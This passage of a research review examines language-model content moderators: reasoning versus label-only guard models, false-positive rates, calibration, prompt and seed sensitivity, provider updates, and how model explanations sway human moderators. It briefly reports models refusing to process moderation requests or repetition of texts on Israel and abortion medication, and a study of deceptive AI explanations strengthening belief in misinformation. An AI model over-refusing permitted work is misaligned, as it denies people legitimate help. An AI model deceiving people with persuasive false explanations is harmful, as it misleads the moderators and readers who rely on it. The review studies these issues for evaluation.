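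The effect also varied between two prompted models that Liu, Gao and colleagues tested as guards. An instruction to reason first raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.7 to 78.6, but GPT-4's only from 79.6 to 79.9. GPT-4o refused to process 37 per cent of the requests, and the researchers counted these cases as verdicts of harm or refusal. If the reasoning prompt reduced the number of refusals, part of GPT-4o's improvement may have come from that rather than from better judgment.

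### The computing cost of written reasons

A generative model has to run once for every token it writes, while an encoder runs once for the whole verdict. Na estimates the difference as

cost with reasons / cost of the encoder ≳ (*T* + 1) × (size of the reasoning model / size of the encoder),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the reasoning. For 100 tokens and models with 1.24 billion and 395 million parameters, the result is 101 × 3.1, or about 317. Na describes the gap more cautiously as roughly a hundredfold.

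The formula assumes that the model reprocesses the whole input for each new token. Most software instead stores the results for text the model has already read (key-value caching), which makes each further token much cheaper. Na acknowledges this in the work on ResponseGuard. Measured times give a very different picture depending on the setup:

| | Without reasons | With reasons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
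| Liu, Gao and colleagues (8 billion parameters) | 13.9 ms | 35.8 ms | 2.6 |
| Sreedhar and colleagues (8 billion parameters) | 19 ms | 51 ms | 2.7 |
| Na (2 billion without reasons, 3 billion with) | 68 ms | 10,120 ms | 150 |

The first two teams used software that processes many requests together on powerful graphics cards, and divided the total time by the number of requests. Their label-only models also generated a short text, about 17 tokens in Liu, Gao and colleagues' test. Na timed each verdict on a less powerful card, with a label-only model that generated no text.

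The time per post in a batch matters more for a platform working through a large queue. At Liu, Gao and colleagues' speeds, one card would need about 3.9 hours to check a million posts without reasons and 9.9 hours with them. The delay for a single verdict matters more when a post or reply must not appear until it has been checked. ResponseGuard is fast enough to check a chatbot's reply after every sentence. It stopped 95 per cent of harmful replies before they were finished, but also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless ones.

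Shorter reasons take less time to generate. In Sreedhar and colleagues' test, full reasons increased the time per request by 171 per cent and one-sentence reasons by 35 per cent. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their model for correct verdicts and deducted points for excessive length only when the verdict was right, so the model could still write more on cases it was getting wrong. This scheme cut the average output from about 280 tokens to 177 with almost no loss of accuracy.

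Training with reasons also takes more computing time. The largest GuardReasoner took about 30 hours of graphics-card time, compared with 21 for the label-only version, not counting the time GPT-4o took to write the reasons. If a platform changes its policy and wants to retrain such a model, it needs new reasons as well as new labels.

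## Confidence, false alarms and repeatability

Most posts on a real platform are acceptable, so even a moderate false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Zhan and colleagues' best fine-tuned model, Mistral NeMo, caught 77.7 per cent of the comments that moderators had removed and wrongly flagged about 22 per cent of those they had not.

Now suppose that it screens a million comments, of which 5 per cent break the rules. It catches about 39,000 of the 50,000 violations, but it also flags 209,000 of the 950,000 acceptable comments. Only about 16 per cent of its flags are right. The table adds two prompted models, whose false-positive rates were about 14 and 3 per cent:

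| Model | Violations caught | Acceptable comments flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned | 39,000 | 209,000 | 16% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 22,000 | 133,000 | 14% |
| Command R+, prompted | 11,000 | 28,500 | 29% |

Zhan and colleagues recommend prompted models for automatic removal, because they are less likely to punish harmless comments, and fine-tuned models to select comments for human review. But about six of every seven comments GPT-4o removed would be acceptable, so the calculation doesn't support using it for automatic removal. About seven in ten of Command R+'s removals would be wrong. Mistral NeMo is more plausible as an aid to reviewers, but they would have to read almost 250,000 comments to find 39,000 violations.

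These shares depend heavily on how common violations are. The 5 per cent figure approximates two estimates that Zhan and colleagues cite, 6.25 per cent for 2016 and 4.28 per cent for 2020. At those rates, 19 and 14 per cent of Mistral NeMo's flags would be right, respectively. At 2 per cent, the removal rate in the live test in *Watch Your Language*, the share would be 7 per cent. The share also varies by community. At a 5 per cent violation rate, it would be about 32 per cent in r/changemyview and 11 per cent in r/science. All of these shares are somewhat too low, because some flags counted as wrong are on violations that moderators missed.

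### Thresholds and calibration

The calculation uses each model's yes-or-no answers. A platform that can read a score for each post can improve precision by raising the threshold. If *p* is the share of posts that break the rules, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When 5 per cent of posts are violations, half of the flags are correct if the false-positive rate is one nineteenth of the recall. Mistral NeMo would need a false-positive rate of 4.1 per cent instead of 22 to reach that precision while keeping its recall of 77.7 per cent. If it reached that rate by raising its threshold, the number of additional violations it missed would depend on how many acceptable posts score as high as the violations do.

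A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of violations, so that 80 per cent of posts scoring 0.8 break the rules. Calibration on one mix of posts doesn't carry over to another. Suppose a model is calibrated on data with one acceptable post for every violation, as in Zhan and colleagues' training sets. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 of a violation. On a platform with 19 acceptable posts for every violation, the odds fall to 4 to 19, and only about 17 per cent of posts with that score break the rules.

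A platform can correct for this by rescaling the scores or moving the threshold, but neither helps if the model gives many acceptable posts higher scores than real violations.

### Reasoning under a strict limit on false alarms

Written reasoning can make that ranking worse even when it improves average accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured how many violations models catch when they may wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of acceptable items. The study tested each model with and without reasoning before the verdict.

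The main task was to label prompts to a chatbot, or its replies, as safe or unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the GuardReasoner data, including its written reasons. They also tested eight models zero-shot. Five were chat models (two Llama and three Qwen2.5), and three were built to reason at length (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output). To turn off reasoning in these three, they started the answer with an empty reasoning section. A second task was to detect whether a chatbot's answer contained claims that its source documents did not support.

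Language models assign a probability to every possible next token. The researchers supplied the beginning of the answer, up to where the label belongs, and read the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe". They rescaled the two to add up to 1 and used the "Unsafe" share as the score. In the reasoning condition, they did this after the model had finished its reasoning.

At the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model was right 80.6 per cent of the time with reasoning and 76.9 per cent without. With reasoning, it had a recall of 76.9 per cent and a false-positive rate of 15.3 per cent. Stricter thresholds reversed the order. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to a platform where 5 per cent of posts are violations:

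| False-positive rate | Recall with reasoning | Recall without | Flags right with reasoning | Flags right without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% | 66% | 91% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% | 42% | 68% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% | 36% | 49% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% | 33% | 40% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the model caught almost three times as many violations without reasoning as with it. Its AUC was also higher without reasoning (0.884 against 0.855), so it ranked unsafe items above safe ones more reliably. Accuracy was higher with reasoning at the 0.5 threshold, but this does not show that reasoning helped the model separate unsafe items from safe ones.

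### How mistakes become confident

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned model's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for items it got wrong. Without reasoning, more of them fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Chegini and colleagues traced how the score changed as the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoned about a safe prompt that it wrongly called unsafe. They cut off the reasoning after each token and read the "unsafe" score, which began at 9 per cent and reached 99 per cent by the end. Without reasoning, the model would have judged the prompt correctly. Even a mistake based on weak reasoning might have scored below a strict threshold, but a score of 99 per cent places the safe prompt among the clearest violations.

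A strict limit on false positives leaves room for very few acceptable posts with high scores. For example, a platform with 10,000 acceptable posts might allow 100 false positives. If 300 of the acceptable posts score 0.99 or more, the platform has to set its threshold above 0.99. It then misses every violation that scores below the new threshold, including many that the model labelled correctly.

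The researchers found the same upward drift when they averaged the scores of many false positives. But they had selected items that the model ended up flagging, so the final scores were bound to be above 0.5, and the averages do not show that reasoning usually pushes safe items towards "unsafe". Reasoning more often did the opposite for the untuned Llama, which cleared 705 of the 1,095 safe items it had wrongly flagged without reasoning and newly flagged only 63 others. Reasoning left fewer false positives, but the model was often nearly certain about those that remained.

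### Prompted models under the same limit

All eight prompted models caught fewer violations with reasoning at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The averages over nine test sets, in per cent, were:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% with reasoning | Recall at 1% without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
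| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning raised accuracy for six models, but only the smallest gained more than three points. At the strict limit, QwQ-32B and K2-Think, both built to reason, lost the most recall, 24 points each.

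Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's recall at the strict limit from 31.8 to 40.0 per cent when the model gave its verdict directly, matching the much larger DeepSeek model. With reasoning, fine-tuning lowered recall from 29.5 to 13.8 per cent.

In the task of detecting unsupported claims, average recall at a 1 per cent false positive rate was again lower with reasoning for every model, though several models did better with reasoning when the limit was 5 per cent. A test set of questions about COVID-19 was a clear exception, with QwQ-32B reaching a recall of 70.6 per cent with reasoning and 26.6 per cent without. Its false positive rate on that set was only 2.4 per cent at the default threshold, so there were few confident mistakes to lower its recall.

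Na found a similar gap between two trained guard models. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the label-only LeanGuard caught 44.8 per cent of harmful items, while the reasoning model caught 10.1 per cent.

Na's study and Apple's both rely on the GuardReasoner data and largely the same public tests, so they are not fully independent. Liu, Gao and colleagues' annotators reported many wrong labels in these tests. Such errors matter more under a strict limit on false alarms, because a model that confidently flags a few violations mislabelled as safe can use up all the false alarms it is allowed. Chegini and colleagues set thresholds for each test set separately, while a platform has to choose a threshold before it sees the next day's posts. All of this evidence comes from chatbot conversations, so someone would need to repeat the comparison on user posts before a platform could rely on the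 exact figures.

### Confidence that a model states in words

Many commercial chat models return text but no token probabilities. A platform can ask such a model to state its confidence as a number, but these numbers work poorly at strict thresholds. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a label and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared this number with the token probabilities for the same prompt. The average recall at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent was:

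| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Stated confidence had zero recall on five of the nine test sets without reasoning and on four with it. The two kinds of score ranked items similarly overall, with average correlations above 0.8, so the researchers attribute the zero recall to the coarseness of the stated numbers. If a model gives its highest confidence to 3 per cent of safe items, for example, the only threshold that keeps the false-positive rate down to 1 per cent is one that flags nothing.

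Telling a model to be careful is more useful. The researchers instructed QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 per cent certain. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, its recall with reasoning at the strict limit rose from 21.5 to 40.1 per cent, and K2-Think's rose from 35.9 to 55.0 per cent. Both models still did better overall without reasoning.

The best remedy in the study was to run a model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. In the COVID-19 test, this raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2 per cent, higher than with either score alone. The gain was smaller in safety classification. The average score was more accurate than the score without reasoning for four of the five Llama and Qwen2.5 models, while recall at 1 per cent changed by between −3.1 and +1.3 points across the five. Averaging kept most of the benefit of each method, but the platform still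 has to pay for the reasoning on every post.

### Small changes in the prompt

A threshold works as intended only if the model keeps scoring posts in the same way, and a change in the prompt that leaves the rules intact can upset this. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models with a reworded instruction and, separately, with the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" exchanged. The table shows how often three small, untuned models wrongly flagged acceptable items in XSTest, which tests for excessive caution, and in a benchmark on ethics:

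| Model and test | Original prompt | Reworded | Letters exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% | 49% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ethics | 100% | 93% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest | 21% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ethics | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest | 34% | 35% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ethics | 26% | 30% | 4% |

Rewording made little difference to Qwen and Gemma, but swapping the letters changed every model's false-positive rate. In the ethics test, Gemma missed only 6 per cent of violations with the original prompt but 46 per cent with the letters swapped. A researcher who tried only one order could therefore conclude that Gemma flags too much or too little, depending on which one. Llama flagged almost everything with the original prompt, so those results are weak evidence of how well it judges content.

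Rewording a policy without changing its meaning can also change a model's verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model judging whether an AI agent broke a policy by republishing copyrighted health information. The model answered "safe" in three identical runs, and again after the researchers put the policy into the passive voice. After two other changes of style that kept the policy's meaning, it answered "unsafe". In one of those answers, it appears to have misapplied a rule against sharing private or confidential information, since the agent had taken the material from a public health website. The paper presents this as an example of failure, so the case doesn't show how common such reversals are.

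Newer models seem steadier on ordinary posts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy, Gemma 4's decision on whether to flag a post stayed the same for 95 per cent of randomly chosen posts, and Qwen 3.5's for 96 per cent. Some of the decisions that changed were right to change, because the longer versions contained exceptions that the short ones lacked.

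These percentages are weak evidence of reliability because only 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe. Between 40 and 50 decisions changed, more than the number of unsafe posts. A model that flagged nothing would have been perfectly consistent. It would be more useful to measure how consistent a model is on the posts it flags at least once.

*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system whose individual verdicts don't depend on how the policy is worded. The system compares each post with stored cases and takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, the platform relabels the affected cases instead of rewriting a prompt, but someone has to decide which old cases the new rule covers.

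### Repeating the same test

A prompted model may also answer the same prompt differently on another run. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much their choices vary. At a temperature of zero, they should always pick the most probable token.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often language models changed their verdicts when they judged the same material repeatedly. It tested them as general judges, not as moderators. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 13.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. A temperature of zero lowered these rates to 2.8 and 7.9 per cent, but GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions. The paper suggests that small rounding differences and the way servers group requests probably cause the remaining variation.

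The rates are imprecise because there were so few questions, and clear violations would probably produce fewer changes. A platform can take a majority vote over several runs, at several times the cost. This reduces random variation but not sensitivity to wording. In the DeepSeek example, all three runs agreed, but a change of style reversed the verdict.

### Fine-tuned classifiers that disagree

A fine-tuned encoder gives a post practically the same score every time because it does not pick words at random, but its training is partly random. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples.

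They kept 35 versions whose training error was close to that of a published model, at most 1.6 per cent higher in relative terms. They repeated the experiment with a different classifier and dataset, training 20 versions and keeping 16. Both classifiers were relatives of RoBERTa. The researchers then tested them on four collections of toxic and harmless text and measured disagreement in two ways:

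| | 35 versions trained on ToxiGen | 16 versions trained on Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The figures in the upper row depend on the number of versions, because a text counts as disputed if even one of the 35 disagrees with the rest. On a typical disputed text, about five versions disagreed with the other 30. The lower row is closer to what happens when a platform retrains its classifier once. About one verdict in 12 or 14 changes, even though the data and average accuracy stay almost the same.

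Gomez and colleagues compare the disagreements between versions to judges deciding cases by coin flip. They argue that a restriction on speech should follow from a rule, so a verdict that depends on a random seed is unjust even if it is correct. The comparison overstates how random the outcomes are, since most versions agree even on disputed texts and a deployed version gives the same verdict each time it sees the same text. But the author of a removed post cannot tell whether an equally accurate version would have left it up, and the platform cannot tell either unless it trains several versions.

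Disagreement also varied with the group attacked. Among the ToxiGen versions, about 35 per cent of texts attacking LGBTQ people were disputed, compared with about 30 per cent of texts attacking women or men. Disagreement was more common on texts that had divided human annotators, but ambiguous language cannot explain all of it, because some occurred on texts about which the annotators were unanimous.

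The test texts were difficult, and many came from sources the models had not trained on. The published ToxiGen model was right on only 58 to 68 per cent of texts in the three outside collections. Its accuracy was 83 per cent on ToxiGen itself, but at least two versions disagreed on 28.6 per cent of texts there. The versions would probably disagree less often on everyday posts. Gomez and colleagues did not test fine-tuned generative models, so the rates may not apply to models like Mistral NeMo.

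### New versions and other providers

A platform that runs its own fine-tuned model decides when to replace it, while one that rents a prompted model may have to accept its provider's updates. In Zhan and colleagues' comparison of two GPT-4o releases, the August 2024 version failed to flag 2,166 comments that the May version had correctly flagged. On the imagined platform with a million comments and 5 per cent violations, the update would have cut total flags from about 227,000 to 155,000, with no change to the rules or the comments.

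Providers do not always announce such changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* describes a system that gives models the same Wikipedia texts every two weeks. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 became much more likely to refuse to repeat texts related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing texts about abortion medication. A platform could detect changes in moderation verdicts by regularly re-running a fixed set of posts.

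Switching providers can change the results more than an update does. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) combined the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases to generate more than 1.3 million sentences. They tested seven commercial systems on these sentences: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four prompted models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

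The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. The systems use different scales, so a gap in scores does not necessarily mean a different verdict. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that the threshold for flagging a sentence was about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.63 for Mistral's. A platform that changed providers but kept its old threshold could therefore flag far more or far fewer posts than intended.

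For the prompted models, the score at which a sentence counted as hate speech also depended on the group it mentioned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o classified nearly every sentence containing certain slurs as hate speech, whatever score they gave it. A single score threshold for all posts would therefore not reproduce such a model's verdicts.

Some of the sharpest disagreements were over praise. Mistral's moderation service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.03 on average. Fasching and Lelkes count high scores for such sentences as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want to remove the sentences. The researchers deliberately gave the prompted models no definition of hate speech, so their results mix differences in judgement with differences in the rule each system applied. A platform can reduce differences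 in the rules by putting its own policy in a general model's prompt, but it has less control over a ready-made moderation service with fixed categories.

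## Experiments with people who read the explanations

A faulty justification does less harm if the reader notices the fault. Kath and colleagues write that explanations are mainly meant to help human moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. Experiments have tested speed and accuracy, and many have also asked participants whether they liked the explanations or felt more confident. These outcomes often don't improve together. People may like an explanation that saves them no time, or decide faster but no more accurately. Most participants were paid online workers rather than moderators.

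### GPT-3's arguments for either side

In an early experiment, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, took 100 tweets and had GPT-3 argue that each one was hateful and, separately, that it was not. GPT-3 wrote a short version and a step-by-step version of each argument. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in the United States, three for each combination of tweet and explanation. The participants rated how hateful the tweet was from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

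| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Short, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |

A short argument for the wrong label moved the average rating by 0.48 points on non-hateful tweets and 0.39 points on hateful ones. Step-by-step arguments for the wrong label had smaller effects, and neither was statistically significant.

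Readers' opinions of an explanation did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. They rated short arguments that hateful tweets were harmless only 2.33 out of 5 for persuasiveness, but still rated the tweets less hateful after reading those arguments. They rated short arguments that a tweet was hateful about as fluent when the tweet was not hateful (3.91) as when it was (3.85).

Wang, Hee and colleagues report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20 per cent of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if most of the people who saw an explanation labelled it differently from most of those who saw none. Each group consisted of three different people, and the original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so some labels would have changed without any explanation. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that the explanations persuaded people.

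In one tweet, a user told readers to ban Nazis before worrying about the user's own tweets. Without an explanation, three people rated it 2, 2 and 4. GPT-3's argument that the tweet was hateful included a hallucinated claim that it downplayed Nazi ideology, and the three people who read this argument rated the tweet 4, 1 and 4. The majority label flipped to hateful, though one reader rejected the argument entirely.

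Showing both arguments brought the average ratings close to those of people who saw no explanation. Wang, Hee and colleagues recommend showing both, and found fewer misclassifications with the step-by-step pairs than with the short ones. But the step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 readers did not scroll to the end. The experiment also does not show how often a model would mislead moderators in practice, because the researchers told GPT-3 which side to argue.

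### Professional moderators

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested 25 moderators employed at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a generic explanation and 800 with a structured one. The generic explanation was the text of the rule the post supposedly broke. The structured explanation marked words in the post and stated their role, such as the target of an attack or a dehumanising comparison.

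Structured explanations saved moderators an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent of the usual 18 seconds. Nine of the moderators became significantly faster. Three became slower, and all three had seen the structured explanations before the other two formats. Generic explanations had no measurable effect on average speed.

Neither format significantly changed accuracy, either overall or on the fifth of posts where the researchers had planted errors. Half of these were harmless posts presented as violations, and half were real violations with a wrong explanation. Trained moderators may therefore be harder to mislead than the online workers who read GPT-3's arguments, although the two experiments also used different explanations and posts.

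In a survey afterwards, 84 per cent of the moderators preferred structured explanations. Sixty per cent said they had used them consistently, compared with 8 per cent for generic ones. The moderators also worked faster with structured explanations, but their decisions were no better.

Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from a human-annotated dataset and added some errors. They avoided generated explanations because the best available model for the task had an F1 of only 53 per cent. Their result therefore shows how useful a format is when most explanations are right. A fine-tuned classifier can supply generic explanations by looking up the rule for its label, but generic explanations saved no time in the experiment.

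Explanations may also affect the people who read them. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured mental discomfort and stereotype activation in Asian and non-Asian participants who judged possible anti-Asian hate speech. Highlighting influential words generally worked better than showing how changes to a post would alter the verdict, and there was less evidence that the highlighting affected the two groups differently.

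### More confidence without more speed

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 online workers to label the themes in excerpts from community discussions, most of them about health and vaccines. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, without reasons. In the main dataset, these workers took between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those without suggestions. Part of the difference may come from an extra question they answered about the suggestions' quality.

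The workers found the suggestions helpful and generally reported more confidence in their answers. Their labels also moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A platform that scores a model against moderators who have seen its verdicts could overestimate the model's accuracy in the same way.

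In *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, a 2026 study of hateful posts with images, agreement between annotators was about the same with model-written hints (a kappa of 0.59) as without them (0.57). The hints may still have influenced the annotators, because agreement could stay the same even if they all moved towards the model's answer.

### When the model's advice is wrong

Newer experiments separate decisions made with correct advice from those made with wrong advice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law each post broke. One group had no help. A second saw one highlighted law with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Each person with help received correct advice on one illegal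 post and wrong advice on another.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, asked each of 124 online workers to classify three news excerpts as left, centre or right, before and after seeing GPT-4o's label and explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that were correct or, for the news excerpts, that matched the publisher's usual political leaning.

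| Task and help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts: one law with a rationale | 86.7 | 46.0 |
| Illegal posts: arguments for and against | 82.0 | 74.0 |
| News: before seeing the model's answer | 68 | 26 |
| News: after label and explanation | 76 | 18 |
| LSAT: label only | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| LSAT: label and explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right law 28 percentage points more often than people who saw a single recommendation. When the advice was correct, they were 4.7 points less accurate (not a statistically significant difference) and took a median of 236 seconds instead of 204. If both accuracy differences are real, showing arguments for and against leads to more correct choices overall when the model is wrong in more than about 14 per cent of cases.

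Besides presenting different arguments, the single-recommendation display highlighted a law before the person had decided, so removing the highlight may account for part of the improvement. People had the most trouble resisting plausible errors, in which the assistant favoured a closely related law, and more easily rejected a law that had nothing to do with the post.

Choosing the right law did not lead to better reasons or milder penalties. Two coders rated the explanations participants wrote for their own reports and found no reliable difference between the three groups. When the wrong advice named an overly broad law, 91.7 per cent of those who had seen arguments for and against chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5 per cent of the single-recommendation group, but this difference was not significant.

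In the news experiment, participants' confidence rose by almost half a point on a seven-point scale. The rise was the same whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the publisher's leaning. Participants changed 51 of their 372 answers. Nineteen changes turned a mismatch with the publisher's leaning into a match and 19 did the reverse, so accuracy stayed at 47 per cent.

People changed 20 per cent of their answers after reading a detailed explanation and 7.5 per cent after a brief one. Among those who had first disagreed with GPT-4o, 42 per cent adopted its label after a detailed explanation and 15 per cent after a brief one. These changes are not clear evidence of error, because a single excerpt may not reflect its publisher's politics. Every participant saw the label and an explanation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

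*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) separates the effect of a false label from the effect of its explanation. 1,192 people rated their belief in news headlines before and after seeing a false label, either alone or with a supporting explanation written by GPT-3. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in misinformation.

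### Explanations that a reader can check

The LSAT results are the best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors. Compared with a label alone, an explanation from a language model made people more likely to accept its correct answers and to correct its wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 per cent, above the model's 60 per cent. But when the model was wrong, they still missed the right answer more than half the time.

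An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation. In moderation, a reader can check a claim about the words of the post, but not one about the author's intention or an earlier argument between two users.

In fact-checking, where verification takes more work, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that online workers relied too heavily on a model's explanation when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, found similar over-reliance when people saw a model's label, confidence and explanation. People trusted the model more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

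Contradictions can also make readers more cautious. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce over-reliance. A moderator might therefore notice a contradiction like the one in GPT-4's answer about the coworkers' racist remarks, but miss a false claim that fits the rest of the justification. If developers remove contradictions but not false claims, the remaining errors could become harder to spot.

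Pointing people to specific evidence made them more accurate in one experiment. *ComplLLM* (2026) asked 232 people to judge the toxicity of conversations between people and chatbots. All participants saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of all annotators. Participants who saw only the group's verdict were right 49.8 per cent of the time. Adding a model's prediction left accuracy at 48.2 per cent, while short descriptions of cues that the group tended to miss raised it to 60.9 per cent.

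In theory, the model's predictions contained more useful information than the cues, but participants did not manage to use it. Short cues were not enough by themselves, since accuracy was 48.0 per cent with those from another method. Even the best result is low for a yes-or-no decision.

Together, these experiments favour explanations that point a moderator to particular words in the post and let the moderator draw the conclusion. The case against fluent arguments for a single verdict is strongest when the verdict is wrong but plausible. None compared the two formats using current models and professional moderators.

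### Longer use and volunteer moderators

All of these experiments were short. Participants in the study by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues judged three excerpts, and the task in Sekwenz and colleagues' study took 10 to 15 minutes. Calabrese and colleagues' moderators spent the longest, roughly 12 hours each for 2,400 posts. Only a third of those posts had structured explanations.

Moderators who use a model for months could start to accept its verdicts without reading the reasons, or learn which kinds of reasons to distrust. The mix of cases also matters, because moderators who see mostly false alarms may begin to dismiss flags by habit, including correct ones with good explanations. Nine in ten posts in the Snapchat experiment broke the policy, but on a platform where violations are rare, most flags may be wrong.

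The evidence on volunteer moderators is more about their preferences than their decisions. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an earlier study of 26 Facebook group moderators and three automated tools, in which the moderators cared more about keeping control of the final decision than about a tool's accuracy. Giving them that control could help a platform persuade volunteers to adopt a tool, but a moderator who formally makes every decision can still follow wrong advice.

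*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for Reddit moderators that combines verdicts from several fine-tuned small models. GPT-4o then explains which models influenced the result and why. The researchers inspected the explanations by hand and judged that they reliably reflected how the system had reached its verdicts. Reliable explanations would help a moderator trace an error to one of the small models, but the inspection does not show that moderators who read them make better decisions.

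### Users whose posts were removed

*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed by moderators. Of these users, 37 per cent did not understand why, and only 18 per cent considered the removal appropriate. The paper also cites a study in which explanations helped guide users' later behaviour, with no significant difference between explanations from people and those from bots.

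Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They estimated how likely each user was to comply afterwards, counting users as compliant if they neither posted far less nor had an unusually large share of their later posts moderated. Compliance was highest after messages from bots. Posting fell most sharply after messages from shared moderator-team accounts.

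Elaborate explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could increase resistance after serious ones. Of 480 interactions tested between wording and circumstances, 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

These are correlations, and moderators may use bots mainly for simple violations that users can easily correct. The researchers also identified bots by their usernames and did not check whether a language model had written the messages. Compliance does not show that the removal was right, since a user who accepts a mistaken removal and keeps posting counts as compliant.

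## Developers' evidence on models trained to apply a written policy

Several developers now try to combine prompting and fine-tuning by training a model to apply whatever policy its prompt contains, so that a platform can change its rules by editing the prompt. Most of the evidence on these models comes from the companies that built them, which have an interest in good results.

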